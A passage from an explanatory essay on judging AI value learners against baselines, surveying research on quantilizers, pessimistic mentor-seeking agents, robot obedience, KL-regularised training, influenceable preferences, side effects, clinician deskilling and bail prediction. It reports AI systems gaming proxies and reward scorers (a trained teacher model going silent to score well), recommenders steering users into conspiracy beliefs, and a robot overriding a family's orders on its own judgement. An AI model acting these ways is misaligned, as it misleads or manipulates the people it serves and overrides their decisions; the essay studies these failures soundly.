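3. The AI then considers taking over for an hour. It draws, say, five courses of action from its model of what the user might do, and picks the one it expects to lead to the most hopeful report at the end.
4. It takes over only if it can show that the likely improvement outweighs the added risk.
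5. After the hour, the process starts again.

Drawing on the user's own behaviour keeps the AI away from actions whose consequences nobody has seen, but it can still allow actions that improve the user's reports while harming the task. For example, a user who eats a cannabis brownie may become much more optimistic and much less likely to succeed. Kosoy calls this corruption and counts it as failing the task, along with manipulating the user and hacking the reports.

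The timeline limits this danger. Suppose the user gives a 99% chance of not failing within the hour, and such forecasts are accurate. Then at most 1% of what the user might do in that hour leads to disaster, and the chance that five draws include a disaster is at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If the user alone has a 30% chance of eventual success, the hour is worthwhile if it raises that chance to at least about 31.5% when none of the draws is a disaster, since 0.951 × 31.5% is about 30%.

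An early informal summary of the protocol relied on the user's confidence in eventual success. Kosoy corrected this, because people mostly want help with tasks they would otherwise fail at. When failure is likely, most apparent successes could be corrupted reports. But people who expect to fail eventually rarely expect to fail within the hour, and Byrnes's account uses this short-term confidence instead.

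If every hour carries the full 4.9% risk, the AI can run for at most 23 hours for a user who starts with a 30% chance of success, because a 24th hour would require a chance of success above 100% to justify the accumulated risk. A longer run needs a smaller hourly risk. Kosoy offers the protocol only as evidence that a useful Hippocratic AI is possible, and expects that stronger assumptions about the user would allow better protocols.

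### Quantilizers in three games

Quantilizers are simple enough to test. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what a designer wants into the proxy the designer wrote down and a hidden remainder. The human demonstrations must be adequate on the hidden part, with an average loss there of at most *k*. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on how the proxy can be wrong.

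| Possible errors in the proxy | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It can overrate an action by any amount, but underrate it only up to a limit | Quantilizing |
| It can underrate an action by any amount, but overrate it only up to a limit | Imitating, or maximising the proxy |
| It can be wrong by any amount in either direction | Imitating |

Quantilizing loses its guarantee in the bottom row because it discards low-ranked actions, any of which might have a large hidden benefit. For example, an assistant that ranked evenings by cost would drop the family's Friday dinners.

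Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. Carey compared the quantilizers with a system that imitated all the attempts and with one that maximised the proxy.

| Task | Proxy | True score | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Speed in finishing | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
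| Hopping robot | Forward lean | Time before falling plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at *q* = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the maximiser on all three tasks. Carey writes in the abstract that they outperformed the baselines, but imitation, the closest thing in the experiment to the unaided human, did somewhat better than the quantilizers on two of the tasks.

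Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation there. Their clear success was the hopping robot at *q* = 0.01, where they learned from roughly the best 38 of the 3,835 attempts. At that setting the bound allows disasters up to 100 times as often as in the demonstrations, so the guarantee hardly explains the result. Carey also points out that the theory applies to an exact quantilizer, while the tested systems only approximated one from a limited sample.

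### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

Quantilizing allows somewhat more risk than the person would take. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that aims to match a human mentor while avoiding anything that has never happened before.

The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. It selects models from the most probable down until their combined probability exceeds β, then follows the policy whose worst result across those models is best. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 96% chance that an online bank is sound and a 4% chance that it will collapse. With β = 0.95, it ignores the possible collapse and moves the family's savings there. With β = 0.97, it has to consider the collapse, so it leaves the money alone or asks the parents.

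To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. The mentor chooses the next action if, under those models, the mentor would beat the agent's worst case by more than a random amount. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst case is zero no matter what the agent does.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. The agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

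The safety result covers any event that has never happened, such as the family losing its home. One of the agent's models matches the true world exactly until that event occurs, after which every reward is zero. The evidence so far can't distinguish this model from the truth, so it keeps its share of the agent's belief. If β is high enough, the agent must take the model into account, and causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent prefers any alternative with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it asks the mentor. It does this without anyone telling it that losing the home is bad, or even describing the event to it.

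The probability that the agent never causes such an event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model and *c* is the gloomy model's weight relative to it. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs β to be at least 0.9999999. A long period in which the mentor makes all the decisions would help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent takes over. The same caution applies to good events. A family that has never been abroad would have to book its first foreign holiday itself.

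The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true world, that its models of the mentor include the mentor's policy, and that the rewards it observes are always above some positive minimum. For a family with partly constructed values, finding a source for those rewards is most of the problem. The agent also requires far too much computation to run except with very simple models, and Cohen and Hutter don't say how long it will take to match the mentor.

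One weakness of the comparison is that it leaves out any harm the agent has already done. At each moment, it compares the agent's future with what the mentor could achieve from the same position. If the agent has already lost half the family's savings, the mentor starts with half the savings too. Kosoy's inequality is stricter because it compares the AI with a user who acted alone from the beginning.

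### When to disobey

A person can give a robot a bad order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers what the person wants from their orders and acts on that estimate. In the paper's model, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights.

In the model, the person is noisily rational, which means they make mistakes but make larger ones less often. At the noise level used in most of the simulations, a person choosing between an option worth 2 and one worth 0 would order the worse one about 27% of the time. These mistakes tend to cancel out over many orders, so the orders together show the person's preferences better than any single order does.

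Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its average estimate of the weights does at least as well, in expectation, as an obedient robot in every round. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier. If its estimates converge on the truth, the robot eventually follows orders only when they are the best available. The guarantee is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's because it applies from the start, but it requires the robot to have the right model of the person.

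A robot with the wrong model can do worse than an obedient one. Suppose the assistant's list of features leaves out the grandmother's company. When the parents order an expensive train ticket so that she can visit, the assistant takes the order for a mistake and cancels it, which saves money but prevents the visit. In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than if they had followed orders. Extra, irrelevant features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but its advantage over the obedient robot still grew and eventually reached the maximum possible.

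Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features in a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the person's orders most probable. Such a robot should agree with almost any single order considered alone, because some set of weights will usually make that order the best choice. The robot therefore obeys for an initial period, ten orders in the experiment, and checks how often it would have agreed with each order alone. If it often disagrees, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it continues to obey. This robot did better than the original when features were missing and as well when they weren't.

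Another advantage of the maximum likelihood estimate is that a robot that uses it behaves the same way even if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is, unlike the theoretically optimal robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually judge when to obey, but that for now designers should make them lean towards obedience.

The tests covered simulated people with fixed weights, in rounds that did not affect one another. A family whose priorities change as it gives orders doesn't fit this model, and the assistant could mistake a change of mind for noise.

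### A person and a model of that person

Quantilizing and Kosoy's protocol both rely on what the person might do, but an AI has only a learned model of that. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI staying close to such a model can still do things the person would never do.

They are concerned with a common way of training language models. Developers start with a model that imitates human text, train it to earn a reward, and penalise it for moving too far from the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, often in units called nats. If the limit is *b* nats, the trained model can always behave in a way that the original model would with probability e⁻ᵇ. For a limit of 10 nats, that probability is about 1 in 22,000.

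The imitation may give a small probability to something the person would never do, because a careful imitator can't rule out an action in a new situation if it hasn't seen the person reject it. Suppose the parents would never empty the pension fund, but the assistant has never seen them in a family crisis, so its model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would empty it during one. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can multiply that probability by up to 10, so it may empty the fund once in 100 times. If the model had given the parents' true probability of zero, the quantilizer would never empty the fund.

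Cohen and colleagues use algorithmic information theory, which measures something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their ideal imitator gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. One simple hypothesis is that the person behaves normally until some new event occurs and then does whatever maximises the reward. No evidence counts against this hypothesis until the event occurs, so the imitator has to give it some probability. A reward-seeking agent can wait for the event and then exploit that probability.

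The number of nats required depends on how complex the event and the reward are. More training data doesn't remove the problem, because the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complex only extremely slowly over a lifetime of data. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an openly available language model, played both the teacher and the student in a conversation. They trained the teacher to earn a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and gave it a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the software that scored the replies gave an empty one a neutral 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget at the beginning, because continuing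 the silence took little of it. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who mentions not wanting to be a bother. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behaviour than one would expect from its budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat version 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat version 88.7% of the time.

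The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can push an imitation towards simple behaviour that people don't display, but not that the best ways of earning reward are simple in general. The behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is also far from catastrophic. But the result still undermines any guarantee that relies on the assumption that staying close to an imitation of a person means staying close to the person.

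Their remedy is a more cautious imitator, which keeps every model of the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. The remaining probability is the chance that the imitator asks for help. The figures below are invented.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy groceries | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Buy a coat | 9.9% | 20% | 9.9% |
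| Empty the pension fund | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask the parents | – | – | 10.1% |

If one of the plausible models is correct, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and it gives zero probability to any action the person would never take.

With this remedy, the learner asks more questions. An earlier theorem shows that the probability of asking falls to zero, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over all time is finite, but this still allows many questions. For example, a probability of 1/√*t* at step *t* satisfies the condition and leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy because nobody knew how to compute a good approximation to it. They suggest that using several models together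 might work, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same possibility.

### What has to be reliable

Each of these guarantees assumes that the AI gets something right about the person. Quantilizers need the probability that the person takes each action, Cohen and Hutter's agent needs a set of models that includes the true mentor, and Milli and colleagues' robot needs the list of things the person cares about. Kosoy thinks some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Designers want an AI that accepts correction in case they have made a mistake in building it, but the same mistake could have damaged its willingness to accept correction. They therefore have to decide which parts to assume are correct, and Kosoy chooses the information about the user's policy and preferences, which can be incomplete but must be reliable.

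Byrnes accepts that Kosoy's protocol would be safe by its own standard if the AI accurately predicted what the user would do and how the user would later judge the results. He doubts that anyone could prove such accuracy for a very capable system without first ruling out that the system has aims of its own and skews its predictions to suit them. Kosoy compares her approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack within its assumptions without anyone having to list them. The comparison is fair, but cryptographers have had decades to test their assumptions, and nobody has tested a model of a family's judgement nearly as thoroughly.

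Constructed values make reliability harder to define. The protocol treats a corrupted report as a failure, and it limits corruption to a multiple of the rate at which users would corrupt their own judgement. But suppose that after a month with the assistant, the parents care less about restaurants and report that things are going well. The limit can't be applied until someone decides whether that change counts as corruption.

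The user's forecasts can at least be checked. If the parents estimate a 1% risk of failure per hour, about 300 hours without a failure would rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. For a disaster they expect once in a million hours, the same check would take more than 340 years.

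## Can the course of events without the learner serve as the baseline?

If the parents care less about restaurants after a month with the assistant, the obvious way to tell whether the assistant is responsible is to compare their values with those they would have developed without it. If we use this baseline, called the status quo trajectory, we don't blame the assistant for changes that would have happened anyway.

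The problem with this baseline is that a value learner changes the people whose values determine the score. If an assistant steers a family towards saving for a year, the parents come to like saving and may rate the year highly. The parents as they would have been after a year without the assistant might rate that same year of saving badly. An evaluator then has to compare two courses of events using two sets of judges, who may disagree.

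### A model in which preferences change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation by extending the Markov decision process. In the standard version, an agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and one fixed reward function scores each step. The extension adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs or mood. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

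To say that an AI influenced somebody, one has to say compared with what. Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy, π₀, under which the system does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states that follows from it:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution from the baseline. By this definition, the assistant has not influenced parents who lose interest in restaurants if they would have done so anyway. A shift counts as influence whether it is accidental or deliberate.

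The definition detects influence without judging it, and some influence is the whole point of a system, as with a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose unambiguous desirability, the rule that Kanwal and Tran describe. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of everything that happens under π, with the version of the person in state θ as the judge throughout. A version is reachable if at least one policy could bring it about. When several policies pass, a further rule, ParetoUD, keeps only those that no other passing policy dominates.

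A system can make real changes and still pass the test. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future Taylor would rather have the career they ended up in, but both of them, and the Taylor who is stuck, think staying stuck is worst, so a system that pushes Taylor into either career passes.

### When only inaction passes

The result is different in the paper's main example, which involves a recommender system and a user, Bob. The system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The two versions of Bob score each step as follows.

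| Judge | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he judges it at each step, will convert him. The first step scores -100, because the original Bob still judges it, but the converted Bob scores each of the next two steps at 100, for a total of 100. Doing nothing scores only 30 in total.

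Unambiguous desirability rules this out. With the original Bob as judge throughout, showing a conspiracy theory scores 110 points less than doing nothing each time. Any policy that might show one therefore fails, which leaves inaction as the only option.

Most readers will accept that verdict, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is on the couch, scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she resents while she is tired but wants once she has energy. Inaction is again the only policy that passes. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana has to explain, on grounds other than the numbers, why energised Diana's opinion counts when converted Bob's does not.

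The test also becomes stricter as the learner becomes more persuasive. A version of the parents is reachable if any policy could produce it, including policies that nobody would run. If the assistant could turn the parents into misers, the misers' objection would be enough to rule out violin lessons, even if the assistant never changes the parents in that way. A comparative standard is supposed to be easier to meet than an ideal one, but under this test a learner fails if a single version of the parents objects, even one that will never exist.

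One could drop the vetoes and score the learner by the natural reward evolution, meaning the values the person would have held without the learner. Carroll and colleagues show a problem with this, using an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it, and he would hate being one. Without the AI he would keep the ambition, so by his natural values the AI should push him into poetry. It would then keep him there, miserable, even after he had lost the ambition. The paper compares eight objectives, and each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be much use.

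### A random recommender in place of none

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues had already tried to quantify how users' tastes would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers substituted a recommender that picks items at random and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

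Each simulated user had a preference represented as a direction on a circle, and most began near 130°. The researchers made users more predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could raise engagement by moving users to one of those points. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of ten interactions each to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. They compared recommenders that maximised immediate engagement, long-term engagement, or long-term engagement with a penalty. The penalised version also had to recommend things that users would have liked with their initial preferences and with their natural ones.

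The table gives total engagement when the researchers used the users' true dynamics for both training and scoring.

| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

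The long-term recommender did best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create and worst by the other two measures. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised system was trained partly on the other two measures, so its better results on them aren't surprising. The more useful result is that it still scored higher when the researchers trained and scored both systems with the learned model instead of the true dynamics. The unpenalised recommender's combined score was 7.17 under the learned model, against a true score of 3.36, while the penalised one's was 15.15, against a true 15.52.

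Carroll and colleagues admit that the approach is conservative. Natural shifts are only one kind of harmless change, so the approach also penalizes others that may be safe. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they can't say whether real users behave like the simulated ones.

A random recommender is also an odd version of doing nothing, because the simulated users drifted under it, towards the opposite side of the circle from where the engagement-seeking systems took them. The idea hardly makes sense for a household, since we would learn little about a family that does its own shopping from an assistant that shopped at random. The same difficulty arises in the 2024 paper's clickbait example, which treats serving ordinary news as inaction. The paper acknowledges that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

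### Three ways of not acting

Even with a clear "do nothing" option, one has to decide when the inaction starts. Researchers who study side effects, meaning changes an agent makes that have nothing to do with its task, have compared several answers. They penalise the agent for the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state, and the baseline can be:

- the starting state, before the agent did anything;
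- the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted;
- the state that would follow if the agent did nothing at this step, given everything it has already done. This is the stepwise baseline, used in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).

Suppose the family has $3,000 in savings on 1 January and would draw $500 a month from it without the assistant. In January the parents ask the assistant to cut the phone bill, which saves $200, so they end the month with $2,700. The table shows what an assistant would do in February if its only aim were to keep the balance close to the baseline.

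| Baseline | Balance at the end of February | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $3,000 | Blocks all the family's withdrawals, and is still $300 short |
| Never acting | $2,000 | Wastes the $200 it saved in January |
| Not acting at this step | $2,200 | Nothing |

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a set of simulated environments for studying side effects, describes the first two faults in general terms. A starting-state baseline treats all natural change as a side effect, and a never-acting baseline can reward an agent for offsetting its own good work. The choice of penalty also matters. *Low impact agency* (2023) distinguishes measures that count only losses from measures that count changes in either direction. A penalty on losses alone would leave the extra $200 in place, but it would still lead the assistant to block withdrawals under the starting-state baseline.

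The stepwise baseline gives the best result in this example, but it suits a value learner badly because it ignores the effects of the learner's earlier actions. If the assistant may shift the weight the parents put on saving by 1 point out of 100 each month, it can pass every monthly test and still shift that weight by 24 points in two years. The baseline can also be very easy to beat in the middle of a task. If the assistant has cancelled the old home insurance and not yet bought the new policy, doing nothing at this step leaves the family uninsured, so almost any policy looks good by comparison.

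For slow changes in values, then, the never-acting baseline is the relevant one, but it is also the hardest to observe, because we can't see how the same family would have changed without the agent. In a simulator, one can copy the starting state and run it forward without the agent. Where small differences grow, as they do in SafeLife, a single run isn't enough, and the baseline becomes a distribution of possible outcomes.

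### Does the default course deserve any authority?

Even if somebody could observe the course of events without the learner, it isn't obvious why a learner should have to match it. Without the assistant, the parents would face supermarket layouts, advertising and social media feeds, all designed to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues call this course "natural" but accept that it may not be good.

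The economist Robin Hanson argues that human values would drift a long way even if nobody built advanced AI. Our ancestors would find many of our values strange or repellent, and we should expect to feel the same about our descendants' values. On this view, much of the fear that AI will lead to a world with alien values is really a fear of the future, and people who would accept such drift in their great-grandchildren need a reason to object when AI is involved.

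This is a good argument against the starting-state baseline. A learner that held the parents to their present values for thirty years would prevent changes that would otherwise have happened. The argument is weaker as a defence of whatever changes a learner causes, because the fact that values will change anyway doesn't make every change equally acceptable. The source of the change matters too. Values ordinarily drift under the varied and often conflicting influence of friends, children, books and arguments, which people can resist. An assistant influences people steadily in one direction, and the company that owns it may profit from that. Hanson doesn't regard the default course as good, either. He has since argued that modern cultures are drifting in ways that harm their own survival, for example through falling birth rates. If he is right, matching the default is a poor aim for anyone.

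In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published the reversal test, which checks whether people favour the present state of affairs merely because it is present. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad should ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If so, they need to explain why the current level happens to be best. If they can't, they are probably showing status quo bias.

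Suppose the parents refuse both an assistant that would make them slightly thriftier and one that would make them slightly less thrifty. Bostrom and Ord allow that such refusals can be reasonable, for instance if the change itself would have drawbacks or risks. The parents also have a defense that isn't available for human intelligence, Bostrom and Ord's main example, because they judge each option by the values they have now. If they give violin lessons a weight of 0.6, a future self who gives them 0.5 or 0.7 will make choices that look slightly wrong to them today. Anyone who holds the value would dislike both changes, so disliking them needn't involve any bias.

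The reply works only for values that are already settled. If the family has never decided how much the violin matters, there is no existing 0.6 to preserve, and a preference for whatever they would have drifted into looks much more like bias. The double reversal test, a second version of the test, helps here. Suppose an advertising campaign is about to make the parents more extravagant, and they would want the assistant to counteract it. Suppose also that once the campaign ended, they wouldn't want the assistant's effect undone, even though they would then be thriftier than they are today. Then they have a reason to want the assistant's influence even without a campaign.

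The default course is therefore useful for measuring how much a learner has changed people, but it is weak evidence of how they ought to turn out. A guarantee such as the Hippocratic principle, which compares an AI with the user acting alone, treats the default course as a minimum, which is easier to defend than treating it as a target.

### When the unaided person changes

Once people rely on a system, they may perform worse without it. If they do, the baseline falls and the system looks better by comparison, although it has not improved.

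The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. A trial there switched the software on some days and off others, so the same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared roughly three months before the software arrived with three months after.

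| Examinations | Number | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after AI arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Whether the AI helped depends on which unaided rate one uses. Doctors with AI were 2.9 points ahead of unaided doctors in the same months, but 3.1 points behind unaided doctors in the months before. Neither gap is statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a similar drop may have inflated the benefits reported in earlier randomised trials, if the doctors in the unaided arm were also regular users of AI.

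The study can't show that AI caused the fall. It compared the periods before and after without randomisation, and the patients differed somewhat between them. Detection fell furthest at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good spell. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and the centres had room for other patients. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) suggested this extra workload as a possible cause. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, arguably the more important figure, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore classes the result as a signal, its label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to confounding.

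A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

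| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. The trial contradicts the Polish study less directly than it seems to, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided performance fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. Their trial also can't rule out a modest loss, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points.

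The baseline may even rise. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who trained with AI later did better unaided than those who trained without it. Okumura and colleagues found in a three-year observational study that unaided detection held steady after AI arrived. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring, but doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

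### Choosing a date and a control group

One response is to fix the baseline at a date before the learner arrived. The Polish centres would then have to beat 28.4%, however much the doctors' unaided skill declined. The learner can't lower a baseline recorded in advance, but the baseline goes out of date. The centres had different patients after the screening programme closed. The family's children also change over three years, and a regret rate from when the eldest was eight is weak evidence of how the parents would cope with a teenager. A fixed date therefore has the same fault as the starting-state baseline.

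Regularly asking people to manage without the learner keeps the baseline current. For example, the parents could do their own shopping for one month in six. This shows what would happen if the assistant disappeared tomorrow, which matters to anyone deciding whether to switch it off. But it also rewards the assistant when the parents become dependent on it, because parents who have forgotten what things cost are easier to outperform.

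A control group that never uses the learner avoids both problems, at least in principle. If a lottery decides which families get the assistant, the others show how spending and values change over the same years without it. Their average is the closest thing to an observed natural reward evolution. It also allows a useful calculation:

lead over current users unaided = lead over the control group + loss of unaided skill.

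If the earlier Polish rate stands in for a control group, this gives 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0, where 2.9 is the AI's apparent lead, −3.1 is the difference between the AI-assisted rate and the earlier rate, and 6.0 is the doctors' decline. The decline would account for more than the AI's whole apparent lead. An evaluator who reports all three numbers can't mistake the doctors' growing dependence on the AI for an improvement in the AI.

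A study needs about 3,800 purchases in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in regretted purchases from 10 to 12 in 100. In practice it needs more, because purchases by the same family resemble one another. Some families in the control group will also start using an assistant on their own.

Measuring regret in both groups doesn't settle whose values should be used to judge the outcomes. One possibility is to show each group an account of how the other's three years went and ask which history they would choose. If parents with the assistant and parents without it both prefer the years with it, the learner passes a weaker form of unambiguous desirability, in which only versions of people who actually exist have a veto, so the hypothetical misers no longer count. This doesn't resolve Bob's case, since users who saw the conspiracy theories and users who didn't would each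 prefer their own history.

A control group also becomes harder to keep over time. Once most families in a town use assistants, shops will set prices with assistants in mind, and music schools may take bookings only through them. Families without an assistant still have to live in that town. As people gradually lose influence over such arrangements to AI systems, the control group shows only what it is like to lack an assistant in a world built around assistants.

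## Can a learner be compared with courts and other institutions?

Institutions keep better records than families do, but it is harder to compare a learner with them because they pursue several aims at once. Researchers know much more about courts that set bail, where the records show what defendants did after their release, than about courts that divide a separating couple's money. The systems in these studies predict behaviour, apply legal rules, draft statements or help to read scans. None is a full value learner, but the studies show what is needed to compare a machine with an institution.

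### The outcomes that bail records leave out

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant outright or set conditions that may mean waiting in jail. The decision depends largely on predicting whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. Scoring a judge and a model on that prediction is difficult because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general difficulty that the human decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes are recorded.

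The gap matters because judges notice things that the records omit. Suppose a judge releases 19-year-olds with two earlier arrests only when a parent comes to the hearing. Most of those released return to court, so a model trained on their records will rate every 19-year-old with two arrests as safe. The model will look accurate when tested on released defendants, but if it made the decisions, it would also release those whose parents stayed away.

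Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), avoided part of the problem by using differences in judges' leniency. Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose that out of 100 defendants each, the lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. The evaluator starts with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and treats the 10 with the highest predicted risk as jailed. If 7 of those 10 missed court, that leaves 80 released defendants and 11 missed appearances, 3 fewer than under the strict judge at the same release rate.

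The model never releases anyone the lenient judge jailed, so the calculation doesn't need any outcomes that are missing from the data. For the same reason, the calculation can show only that a model is better at choosing whom else to jail, and it gives no evidence about whom to release.

The study's best-known figures come from about 758,000 New York City cases between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, ranking defendants by predicted risk could have cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures. Comparing lenient and strict judges was not enough to produce these figures, so the researchers also had to assign likely outcomes to jailed defendants based on released ones with similar records. New York has since changed its bail law, and the figures describe the system before that change.

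### Aims that the model ignores

In the New York analysis, a failure meant a missed court date, because state law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. Judges may still have had other aims. A model that does better than they do on missed court dates could do worse on something else they cared about, a danger Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted-payoff bias.

Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. One is a single parent with a 30% chance of missing court, and the other is a man with no dependants and a 25% chance. The judge releases the parent, while a model that counts only missed court dates would release the man. Releasing the man means 0.05 fewer missed dates on average, but it leaves a household without its carer. The judge's choice is better if losing the carer matters more than a twentieth of a missed court date, and most people would probably agree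 that it does.

Kleinberg and colleagues responded by checking additional measures. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. This is the dominance approach again, and it makes the result much more convincing than an improvement on one measure would. But it can't cover aims that nobody recorded, such as keeping someone in a job. Even some recorded aims are hard to check. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, who study discrimination in bail decisions, point out that selective labels also make it harder to measure an algorithm's discrimination.

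A family court would be even harder to compare with a learner. It considers the children's welfare, each parent's contribution and what both parents can live on, and its files record few of the results of its decisions.

### A judge, an algorithm and the two together

A randomised trial need not rely on differences between judges. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of the cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores calculated from age and nine facts about criminal history. A formula combined these scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommended either cash bail or release on a signature. People who owe cash bail can still go home if they pay it.

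The researchers call it a false negative when a released person goes on to offend, and a false positive when the judge demands cash from somebody who would not have offended if released. Nobody can count the false positives directly. The trial can still show whether the scores changed their number, because random assignment gives both groups, on average, the same share of people who would have behaved well. Each of those people is either correctly released or a false positive. Therefore

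change in false positives = −(change in correct releases).

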